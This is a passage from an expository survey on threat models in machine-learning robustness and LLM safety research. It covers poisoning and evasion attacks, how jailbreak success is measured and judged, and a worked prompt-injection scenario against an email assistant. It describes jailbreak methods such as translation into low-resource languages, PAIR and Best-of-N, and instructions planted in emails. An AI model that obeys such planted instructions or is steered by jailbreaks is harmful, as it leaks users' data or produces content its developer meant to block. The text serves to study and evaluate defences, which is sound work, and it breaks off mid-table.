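# Explicit threat models in machine learning robustness and AI safety research

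## What a threat model is and how it reached machine learning

In computer security, a threat model is a description of the attacker against whom a system is claimed to be secure, covering the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The threat model for a spam filter, for example, might describe a spammer who can write any message but cannot log in to the mail server and switch the filter off. Security researchers expect any paper that proposes a defence to include a threat model. Over about twenty years, this expectation has spread to machine learning, first in work on spam and malware detectors, then in image recognition, and lately in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants.

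*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, uses the usual division into three parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is the outcome that counts as a success for the attacker. With a malware detector, the goal is usually to get a malicious program accepted as harmless, and perhaps nobody wants to cause the opposite error. Knowledge is what the attacker has found out about the system: the algorithm, the training data, the parameters (the numbers that a model acquires in training), or only the answers it returns. Full knowledge is called white-box, none is called black-box and anything between is called grey-box, though authors disagree about where white-box begins. Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the system and how much of it, such as altering each pixel of an image by at most a fixed amount.

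Some accounts add a fourth part, strategy. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first ten years, write the whole thing as one optimisation problem:

$$D^\star \in \arg\max_{D' \in \Phi(D)} A(D', \theta)$$

Here $D$ is the material the attacker starts from, such as a batch of spam. The attacker's capability is represented by $\Phi(D)$, the set of altered versions the attacker can produce. $\theta$ is what the attacker knows, and $A$ scores how well an altered version serves the goal. Strategy is the attacker's method of searching for the best $D'$. An ideal attacker's strategy therefore follows from the goal, knowledge and capability, which is a fair reason to leave it out of the threat model. Including it also carries some risk, because a defence that works against one search method may fail against another.

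Threat modelling is the engineering process of listing what could go wrong with a system and who could cause it, so that the people building the system can decide what to fix. Microsoft's well-known STRIDE checklist helps engineers do this by taking them through six kinds of threat, from spoofed identities to stolen privileges. Engineers then rank the threats, partly by likelihood and damage. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from this tradition and cites NIST's guide to risk assessment, which covers threats, vulnerabilities, impacts and likelihoods. A researcher's threat model, by contrast, contains no likelihoods. It specifies one attacker, and the researcher's claim is conditional on that attacker. This sense prevails in machine learning. *On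 managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) compares two of the field's main surveys and notes that both use "threat model" to mean the adversary's capabilities and goals.

### Origins in cryptography

The field's oldest working assumption is that the attacker knows the system's design. This is the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*. He listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use on campaign. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, which an army can change overnight, has to stay secret.

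Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and add two tests for anything a defender still wants to hide. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input pass both tests. A fixed vector added to every output of a neural network fails the second, because an attacker who can work out the expected output can subtract it from the observed one to recover the vector.

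A century after Kerckhoffs, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave the classic treatment of an attacker's capabilities in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), which studied the exchanges of messages by which two computers set up a private conversation. Their attacker can read, alter and replay every message, and can open conversations of his own as a legitimate user, but he cannot break the encryption, which Dolev and Yao assumed to be perfect. This model is unrealistic because it gives the attacker too much power over the network and too little against the cipher. But it defines the permitted moves so precisely that, for some classes of protocol, Dolev and Yao could give a procedure for deciding whether any sequence of those moves reveals the secret. An attacker who exploits a weak cipher can still break a protocol that passes this test.

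Cryptographers of the same years, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali among them, learned to say the same kind of thing about the ciphers themselves. A standard definition runs as a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, a referee encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker $\mathcal{A}$ whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length $n$,

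$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}\ \text{guesses correctly}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The goal is to tell two messages apart. The attacker knows the algorithm, can obtain encryptions of messages he chooses, and has a limited amount of computing time. About strategy the definition is silent, and that is where its strength lies: "for every attacker" includes the ones nobody has thought of yet.

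Machine learning researchers borrowed cryptography's vocabulary but generally have no comparable proofs. NIST's current taxonomy of attacks (2025) notes that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so most mitigations are used because they seem to work in practice. Most everyday encryption also lacks such a proof, but it is provably secure under the stated assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Some defences against altered images do come with a mathematical guarantee. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the guarantee generally covers only a specific set of examples, for which no alteration below a certain size changes the model's answer. For all other images, researchers have to approximate a test against every possible attacker by trying hard to break the defence themselves.

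### From spam filters to neural networks

Spam was a concrete example of the problem, because spammers rewrite their messages as soon as a filter learns to catch them. By 2004 two groups had shown how to alter messages so that simple filters let them pass. Two years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published the field's first general taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They classified attacks by whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes a finished model, whether the target is one particular input or any error will do, and whether the attack lets bad material through or causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The paper also bounds how much work an attacker has to do, an early attempt to quantify the adversary.

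Experiments soon quantified the attacker's capabilities too. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes poisoning attacks, which change a model's training data, on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail it sees. An attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless or, with a more focused attack, keep victims from receiving specific emails. Because the paper states the capability behind both goals, a reader who thinks 1% is too much control for a spammer can dispute that figure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, then made the adversary itself a subject of study, presenting two ways to model its capabilities and discussing what it can know.

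In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the victim's training data, and acknowledged that the second assumption is generally unrealistic. They kept it because it allows a worst-case analysis and because a real attacker could collect a substitute data set from the same source.

In 2013 two groups independently found, using much the same mathematics, how to compute what we now call adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, came from security. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; open copy 2017), studied evasion, in which the attacker changes inputs to an already trained model. They simulated attackers with increasing knowledge of the system and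 increasing ability to manipulate samples, so that a designer could see how well a classifier held up against stronger attackers.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises the results. Support vector machines, a popular type of classifier at the time, could be evaded with as few as five modifications, both by an attacker with perfect knowledge and by one who knew the type of classifier but could not compute its decision function. Neural networks mostly withstood the basic attack, but they could be evaded when an attacker with perfect knowledge also used mimicry, which steers the altered sample towards known harmless ones. A designer who tested only the basic attack would have concluded that the neural network was safe.

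The other group worked on deep learning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the network assign $x + r$ a chosen wrong label, and found changes too small for people to notice. They named no attacker and gave no security motive, and none of the paper's thirteen references is a paper on security. They treated the finding as a puzzle about how networks represent images. NIST later referred to the "threat models" of both 2013 papers and described an adversary who can inspect the entire model, but Szegedy and colleagues had not described such an adversary themselves.

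Szegedy and colleagues claimed that tiny changes to an input can fool a neural network, and one example is enough to prove this. Researchers who propose a defence claim that no such change exists, or that nobody will find one, so they must state which changes count. In Szegedy and colleagues' paper, the smallness of the changes made the result more puzzling. Much of the later work on defences adopted it as a rule about what an attacker can do.

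In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) complained that work was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation with no shared vocabulary. They proposed one threat model for the whole field. It begins with the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could interfere. In a self-driving car, these run from the road sign through the camera and the digital image to the model and the brakes. The threat model then covers the attacker's capabilities, in which Papernot and colleagues include what the attacker knows. Finally, it covers the attacker's goals, which are to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional trio of computer security, or to violate privacy.

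The survey by Papernot and colleagues also explains why a threat model must limit the attacker's capabilities. An attacker who can change training data without restriction can make the model learn anything, so no defence is possible. With a limit, researchers can prove theorems. For example, the survey cites an older result that if an attacker controls a share $\beta$ of the training examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ unless $\beta \le \epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. An error rate of 10% can therefore be guaranteed only if the attacker controls at most about 9% of the examples.

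A common grid also shows which kinds of attack have no published examples. When Papernot and colleagues sorted published attacks on trained models by the attacker's knowledge, access and goal, they listed several in which an attacker who could reach the model only through its sensors and pre-processing wanted a wrong answer, but none in which the same attacker wanted private data. In the version published in 2018, they add an earlier step, which is to identify whom a system's operators trust. They distinguish the owners of the data, the providers of the system, its consumers, and outsiders who can only influence its inputs, and they let each be trusted, untrusted or partly trusted.

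Tabassi and colleagues drew on the taxonomies of Barreno, Huang, Biggio and Papernot for a 2019 NIST draft on terminology, which the agency withdrew in 2023 in favour of a new series. The March 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and covers generative models separately.

### Why a defence needs a threat model

Carlini and colleagues argue for explicit threat models mainly on scientific rather than security grounds. A scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, they argue, a proposed defence is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable.

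The two halves of that dilemma correspond to two readings of a claim such as "this classifier is robust". The modest reading is that it is robust against the kinds of attack the researchers had in mind. If somebody breaks the classifier, they can reply that they never meant that kind of attack, and nobody can show otherwise because they wrote nothing down. Read literally, the claim means that the classifier is robust against everything. No experiment is needed to show that this is false, since an attacker could flip bits in the network's stored parameters, corrupt the software that feeds it, or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

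Stating the conditions also limits which attacks can refute a paper's claim. If a paper claims robustness to changes whose $L_2$ norm (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images) is at most 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must stay within that limit to count as a break. Fooling the classifier with a different sort of change is useful research, and may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not contradict the claim.

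*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which adopts the same three-part definition, lists the threat for which each of its fourteen defended models was originally intended. It gives both a distance measure and a maximum size of change for six models, a measure but no size for two, and only the word "General" for the other six, meaning that the defence can be used under any threat model. The missing sizes matter because Dong and colleagues found that which of two defences is more robust can depend on how large a change the attacker may make, so a claim that one defence beats another may hold only for some sizes.

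People sometimes study robustness with no attacker in view, and it is tempting to think that they can skip all this. Carlini and colleagues consider two such motives. One is reliability. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so random testing can hardly tell that system from a perfect one, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might. The other motive is to compare machines with people, who do not lose their grip on an image because of a faint pattern of noise. In both cases the quantity of interest is a worst case, which they write as

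$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

For each input $x$ with correct label $y$, the expression uses the permitted variant $x'$ on which the model $f$ does worst according to the error measure $L$, then averages that error over inputs. The condition under the "max" is the capability part of a threat model, and without it the expression has no definite value. The attacker here serves to define a worst case, and the argument seems to me equally sound whether an engineer is worried about fog or vandals.

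A claim can be testable, however, and still concern an attacker who does not exist. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords), in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images rather than computing minimal changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on mathematical distance match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one. This justifies rejecting defences that fail the restricted test, but gives little reason to trust those that pass.

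Authors can also choose an attacker who is easy to beat. Carlini and colleagues single out the "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware that there is a defence. A claim to stop this attacker is precise and can be refuted, but they see no justification for studying it, because many defences that stop such an attacker have failed against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

### A worked example: the email assistant

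Suppose a company sells an email assistant built on a language model. The assistant can search the user's mailbox, summarise messages and send replies. Anyone who has the user's address can send it text, and so can try a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions that a third party plants in material a language model reads for its user. In the terms of Papernot and colleagues, the sender is an outsider who influences the input. The company adds a filter, a second model that withholds suspicious messages from the assistant, and advertises that "our filter blocks 99% of attacks".

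When a researcher gets the assistant to leak a message, the company may reply that it did not mean that kind of attack. But if it meant every kind, its claim is already false, because a thief with the user's password can get the messages.

The number is also unclear. If it refers to messages, and each hostile message has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, then an attacker who sends ten has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance. Assuming independence favors the defender, because somebody who finds one wording that passes can use it on every customer. If the number refers to the best single attack in a test, it can understate the risk. Three attacks may each succeed on a different 1% of mailboxes, in which case an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 3%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a target as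 lost if any of the attacks works on it.

With every part of the threat model in place, and with figures invented for the purpose, the claim might read:

> The attacker wants the assistant to send the text of any message in the mailbox to an outside address without the user's request. The attacker has working copies of the filter and the assistant, including their parameters, but does not know the mailbox's contents or the new random marker that the assistant generates each session to delimit email text. The attacker can deliver up to ten plain-text messages to each mailbox from an ordinary outside account, and can change nothing else. Before sending them, the attacker may make 100,000 trial runs on the copies and may design the messages to beat this particular filter. Under these conditions, the attacker succeeds on at most 1% of the mailboxes in our test pool, and the filter withholds at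 most one legitimate message in a thousand.

The working copies follow Kerckhoffs's principle. The principle also allows the random marker to be secret, as long as nobody can get the assistant to reveal it during a session. The last clause is needed because a filter could stop every attack by withholding all mail. Carlini and colleagues likewise tell authors to report accuracy on ordinary inputs.

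It is now possible to say in advance which results would count against the company.

| Experiment and result | Does it refute the claim? |
|---|---|
| Testers with copies of both models write ten messages for each of 500 mailboxes; the assistant leaks a message from 20 of them | Yes. The rate is 4%, and the limit is 1% |
| The same test yields leaks from 6 mailboxes | No. A true rate of 1% would often produce 6 by chance |
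| The filter withholds 30 of 10,000 legitimate messages | Yes. The limit would allow about 10 |
| The filter stops 4,990 of 5,000 injections from an old collection | No, and it supports the claim only weakly, since nobody wrote those texts to beat this filter |
| Testers get leaks from 40 of 500 mailboxes after two million trial runs | No. They exceeded the stated number of runs |
| A planted message makes the assistant give the wrong time for a meeting | No. The attacker in the claim has a different goal |
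| Testers get leaks by hiding instructions in an attached PDF file | No. The claim covers plain-text messages only |

The last three results would still be worth publishing and might persuade the company to widen its claim. The restated version is also useful before anyone runs a test, because a customer whose suppliers send invoices as PDF files can see that it does not cover them.

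## What the attacker wants

An image classifier gives every input one label from a fixed list, so an attacker's goal can be written as a condition on that label. As before, $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original image, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered image. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, $f(x') \neq y$, such as a car failing to recognize a stop sign. A targeted attacker chooses a label $t$ in advance and wants $f(x') = t$, such as a door camera mistaking him for a particular colleague. The targeted goal is usually harder because fewer labels satisfy it. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, more than a hundred of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so an untargeted attacker can succeed by getting one kind of terrier labeled as another.

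Even with goals this exact, the attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attacker reaches the goal) depends on what goes into the denominator. Dong and colleagues score an untargeted attack only on images that the classifier labelled correctly to begin with:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x'_i) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}.$$

The benchmark calculates the success rate of a targeted attack over all the images. For an untargeted attack, it uses only the images the model classified correctly before the attack. This restriction matters because one of the defended ImageNet models gets only 52.4% of unaltered images right. Without it, an attacker who did nothing would have a success rate of 47.6% against that model.

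Both goals are attacks on integrity, in the traditional division into integrity, availability and confidentiality. An attack on availability, such as Nelson and colleagues' attempt to make a spam filter useless, aims to cause a high rate of errors rather than any particular error. An attack on confidentiality aims to obtain information. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a given item was in a model's training data. Researchers can set this up much like the cryptographers' guessing game, in which a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to include a record and the attacker has to guess the result noticeably more than half the time. In model stealing, the attacker queries a model to build a copy $g$ such that $g(x) = f(x)$ on most inputs of interest. In all these cases a short program can check whether the attacker has won.

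### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. No short program can check for that, because somebody has to decide what the developer meant and whether a piece of text is harmful. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, point out that views of what is harmful vary with factors such as culture, upbringing and age. They list three goals that a researcher can give the attacker. The narrowest is to make the model produce one exact string. This is as easy to check as a targeted misclassification, but hardly anyone outside research wants a model to recite a given sentence. The widest is to get any unwanted output, which covers every real attacker but is nearly impossible to test. The third goal, between these two, is to get a reply that carries out a particular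 forbidden instruction, and the common jailbreak benchmarks use this version.

An attacker wants a harmful output and does not have to ask for it openly, so a defence that looks only for harmful requests can fail. Schwinn and colleagues examined a defence with a mathematical guarantee, in which a second model checks every substring of the user's input and the system refuses if any of them is a harmful instruction. The guarantee assumes that the attacker states the harmful request somewhere in the input. They replaced the incriminating words with vague ones, used an optimised string of characters to steer the model, and obtained a harmful reply without the second model flagging the input.

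Researchers who test jailbreaks usually compute the success rate over a list of forbidden requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \ \text{for some}\ t \le K\big],$$

where $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's $t$-th reply to it, and $K$ is the number of replies the attacker may collect. $J$ is the procedure that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Whatever the paper's introduction says about the attacker, $J$ is the goal that the experiment tests.

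### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest choice of $J$ is a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that", with any reply that contains none of them counted as a success. But a model can answer without refusing and still give no useful help. In 2023 a widely cited paper reported that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the beginning of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result, read the full replies, and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

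Five people rated 1,361 replies, produced with 17 jailbreaks on four models, for how well the jailbreak had worked, on a scale rescaled to 0 to 1. Phrase matching gave scores that were on average 0.484 higher than the human ratings. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who used it to find the strongest jailbreak would have tended to pick a weak one.

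Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests and three versions of $J$. Translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% when measured by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model following Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions. It ranked first of the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. The researchers read one model's 50 replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The study is small and the researchers claim no statistical significance, but a 93-point gap on the same attack is hard to attribute to chance.

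Matching refusal phrases can also undercount successful attacks, since a model may apologise and then answer in full. Looking for signs of agreement instead does not help much. Schwinn and colleagues counted an attack as successful when Llama 2 began its reply with a set affirmative phrase, and reached a 100% success rate, although in some cases the model then derailed and repeated itself.

The rule does better on some samples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six ways of judging replies and finds that phrase matching has a false positive rate of 23% and agrees with people about 80% of the time, roughly as often as a purpose-built safety model. The rule presumably scores well when most replies are either plain refusals or proper answers.

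Some researchers have instead judged replies with filters for toxic language. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can be rude without answering the question, or dangerous but polite. In Souly and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation filter was the only older method that scored replies too low on average. On replies that people considered at least partly successful, it was off by 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

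### Language models as judges

Most researchers now give the request and the reply to another language model and ask it whether the jailbreak worked. The judge may be a general chat model with written instructions or a classifier trained for the job. Estimates of these judges' accuracy range from about 90% to little better than chance.

The high figures come from Mu, an independent researcher who ran six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. On the first set, of 400 replies, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, Souly and colleagues' judge 89.5%, and the classifier from HarmBench, a common jailbreak benchmark, 88.3%. JADES breaks each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, which may well explain its lead, but its developers also built this set of replies. The second set contains no refusals and only 73 real successes among 330 replies,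 so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time. One judge reached 85.5% accuracy on this set even though more than a third of the replies it labelled successes were failures.

The low figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of one model's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of another's. Much of the contrast with Mu comes from how the auditors chose their sample. To save money, they had people label only replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. This excluded almost all refusals, which any competent judge recognises, so the other judges' scores did not benefit from these easy cases. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the replies harmful, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages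 for harmful and harmless.

Such a sample is an unfair test of judges in general, but it is close to what they face when an attacker makes many attempts. The audit included an attack called Best-of-N, which can send up to 10,000 variations of a request and keep the highest-scoring reply. If a judge wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless replies as harmful, and the errors are independent, then 10,000 harmless replies will almost certainly include at least one that counts as a success. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the auditors corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards. They corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. This cannot account for successes that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had marked as safe.

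Missed successes can be the larger error. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human majority votes on 596 replies, and reports each judge's recall (the share of real successes it finds) as well as its precision. On any one sample,

$$\text{reported successes} = \text{real successes} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would count about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would count six or seven successes for every 100 real ones. A model developer could cut the reported attack success rate more than tenfold by changing only the judge.

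On a larger collection of 11,100 labelled replies, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, found that GPT-4o agreed with people fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. LlamaGuard3, a model built to flag unsafe text, scored about zero. The labelling may have favoured GPT-4o slightly. Human reviewers re-checked a reply when the first human score differed widely from those of two model judges, one of them GPT-4o, so an error that all three shared would have escaped review. Taking a vote among several judges does not reliably prevent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes requests on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels.

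### Whether the answer is any use

A person who asks for harmful instructions presumably wants instructions that work. Souly and colleagues built their scoring around this goal, and asked a language model to rate each reply on

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two are five-point ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These scores were on average only 0.012 higher than the human ones, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that figure, and the average size of the error was 0.077. When the researchers applied the method to 37 published jailbreaks and 313 forbidden requests, only two of the jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. The models were still far from safe, because an attacker who used the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all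 three models tested.

Many jailbreaks did poorly partly because they made the model worse at answering. Souly and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on a model trained not to refuse, where there were no refusals to overcome, and on harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most.

Graded scores can also mislead. A judge that does not know the subject will give full marks to a reply that is specific and convincing but wrong. Researchers also tend to turn the grade back into a yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success, and a reply can get that with the top rating for detail and only two out of five for being convincing. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes another error, in which a model asked about physical assault writes about assault on the internet. The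 reply is harmful but no use to the person who asked. The paper proposes comparing each reply with a reference answer, made by splitting the request into less harmful steps and asking language models about those. The quality of the reference is therefore limited by what those models know.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to check correctness without a judge. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attacker loses,

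$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}},$$

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model did answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of the mathematics questions right. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, cost it about 91% of that, which leaves an accuracy of roughly 8%. Simpler attacks cost almost nothing, and how often a jailbreak got past the refusals gave no clue to how good the answers would be. Rewriting a question can of course garble it. The researchers therefore also tested a version of PAIR with orders to leave the question itself alone.

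*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether jailbreaks leave models too confused to be dangerous. The study, done at Anthropic, used 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced attackers, and five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with the maximum thinking allowed, lost 7.7%, and it lost 2% under the best attack on Anthropic's deployed filters. Nikolić and colleagues had earlier compared three Llama models and found no such advantage for larger models. Multiple-choice questions only roughly represent real misuse, and in a preliminary test on a longer task with tools, a variant of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers of the strongest models not to rely on jailbreaks making the answers worse.

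Usefulness is the right measure of a reply for an attacker who means to act on it, but not for a prankster who wants a screenshot that will embarrass the company, or for a regulator checking whether the model obeys its developer's policy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would have failed in practice. Under that definition, an attack that produces unworkable bomb instructions still succeeds. There are good reasons to count it as a success, as long as the paper states that it does so.

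### Ten replies, three success rates

Suppose a researcher sends a model ten forbidden requests, each with the same jailbreak, and gets one reply to each. The researcher scores each reply in three ways: whether it lacks a refusal phrase, whether a language model classifies it as complying, and whether a specialist thinks it answers the request correctly.

| Replies | Number | No refusal phrase | Judge's verdict | Correct and usable |
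|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology, then a full and correct answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The request, translated or repeated | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Incoherent text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent instructions with a fatal mistake | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful text on a different subject | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full and correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attack success rate** | **10** | **70%** | **50%** | **20%** |

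The attack success rate falls from 70% under the loosest definition of success to 20% under the strictest, although the model's replies are the same. Phrase matching, the loosest definition, misses one of the two replies that would have helped the attacker, so the strictest definition does not just count a subset of the same replies.

If the developer then adds a defence that turns the two repetitions and the incoherent text into refusals, the success rate by phrase matching drops from 70% to 40%, which a paper could report as an improvement. The rates by the other two measures stay the same. If the ten replies had been ten attempts at a single request, all three definitions would give 100%, because the usual formula counts the attack on a request as successful if any reply succeeds.

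### Prompt injection

Prompt injection often brings back a goal that a program can check. An attacker who plants instructions in an email may want the assistant to forward a message or make a payment, and either the payment went through or it did not. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) on this. In it, a language model with tools for tasks such as email and banking works on a user's request in a simulated environment, where some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Every attacker's goal comes with a small function,

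$$g(s_{\text{before}}, s_{\text{after}}) \in \{0, 1\},$$

which compares the state of the environment before and after the run. For a theft, it might look for a new transfer to the attacker's account. A separate function checks whether the assistant also finished the user's own task.

What the model writes is mostly irrelevant under this kind of scoring. An assistant that forwards the mailbox fails even if it warns the user that the email is suspicious, while one that says it will obey the attacker but then does nothing does not fail. Scoring therefore doesn't require matching refusal phrases and usually doesn't require a judge.

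A function that checks whether an attack succeeded tests for a narrow goal. If it checks for a message to one address and the assistant sends the stolen text to another by mistake, the attack counts as a failure even though the text has leaked. An attacker may also want something that leaves no trace in the environment, such as a summary that makes one supplier look better than its rivals, and the researcher must then go back to judging text. Jailbreak tests that involve tools have the same difficulty. Nikolić and colleagues note that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for assistants that use tools, has steps that a program can verify but still needs a language model to decide whether a phishing email is convincing.

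A zero from the checking function also doesn't show why the attack failed. The assistant may have ignored the planted instructions, or it may have tried to follow them and used the wrong tool. In the second case the developer has no defence, because the attack failed only through the model's mistake, and the next version may be capable enough to complete the attacker's task.

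## What the attacker knows

An attacker who has a copy of a model can attack it in more ways than someone who can only send it messages. Many cases fall in between, because an attacker may know about some parts of a machine learning system and not others.

An attacker who knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and weights (its parameters) can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each pixel of an image so that the model's error grows fastest. An attacker with the training data, or data like it, can train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target. This helps because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another. Someone who knows how a defence works can design an attack around it. Knowing the preprocessing, meaning whatever the system does to an input before the model receives it, also helps. For example, an attacker who knows how a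 system shrinks photographs can prepare one that shows something different after shrinking.

The form of the output matters because a detailed output can make up for missing weights. Suppose an image classifier returns a score $s(x)$ for the correct label. The attacker can then estimate the gradient one pixel at a time by sending two slightly different images,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

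where $e_i$ changes only pixel $i$ and $h$ is a small number. If the classifier returns only a label, the two images nearly always get the same answer, and the attacker has to search for places where the label flips. With a language model, the attacker may see only the text of the reply, or also the log probability of each token, which shows how likely the model considered each word or piece of a word.

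### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Most papers sum this up with one of three labels. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines what researchers mean by them. It surveys the 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences against them among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences (CCS, NDSS, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) published from 2019 to 2021. Two team members independently answered the same twelve questions about each paper, then met to compare their answers. About half of the 88 papers are on evasion, 63% run their tests on images, and 89% consider only neural networks.

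The labels have no fixed meaning. The table shows how six of the papers, identified by first author, describe their attackers.

| First author | Label | Knowledge of the model | Data and substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co | White-box | Architecture and parameters | All the training data |
| Shan | White-box | Architecture and parameters | No training data |
| Xiao | White-box | Structure and parameters | Not specified |
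| Hui | Grey-box | Almost everything, including the architecture | No training data |
| Tang | Black-box | Architecture and training settings, but not the parameters | Part of the training data |
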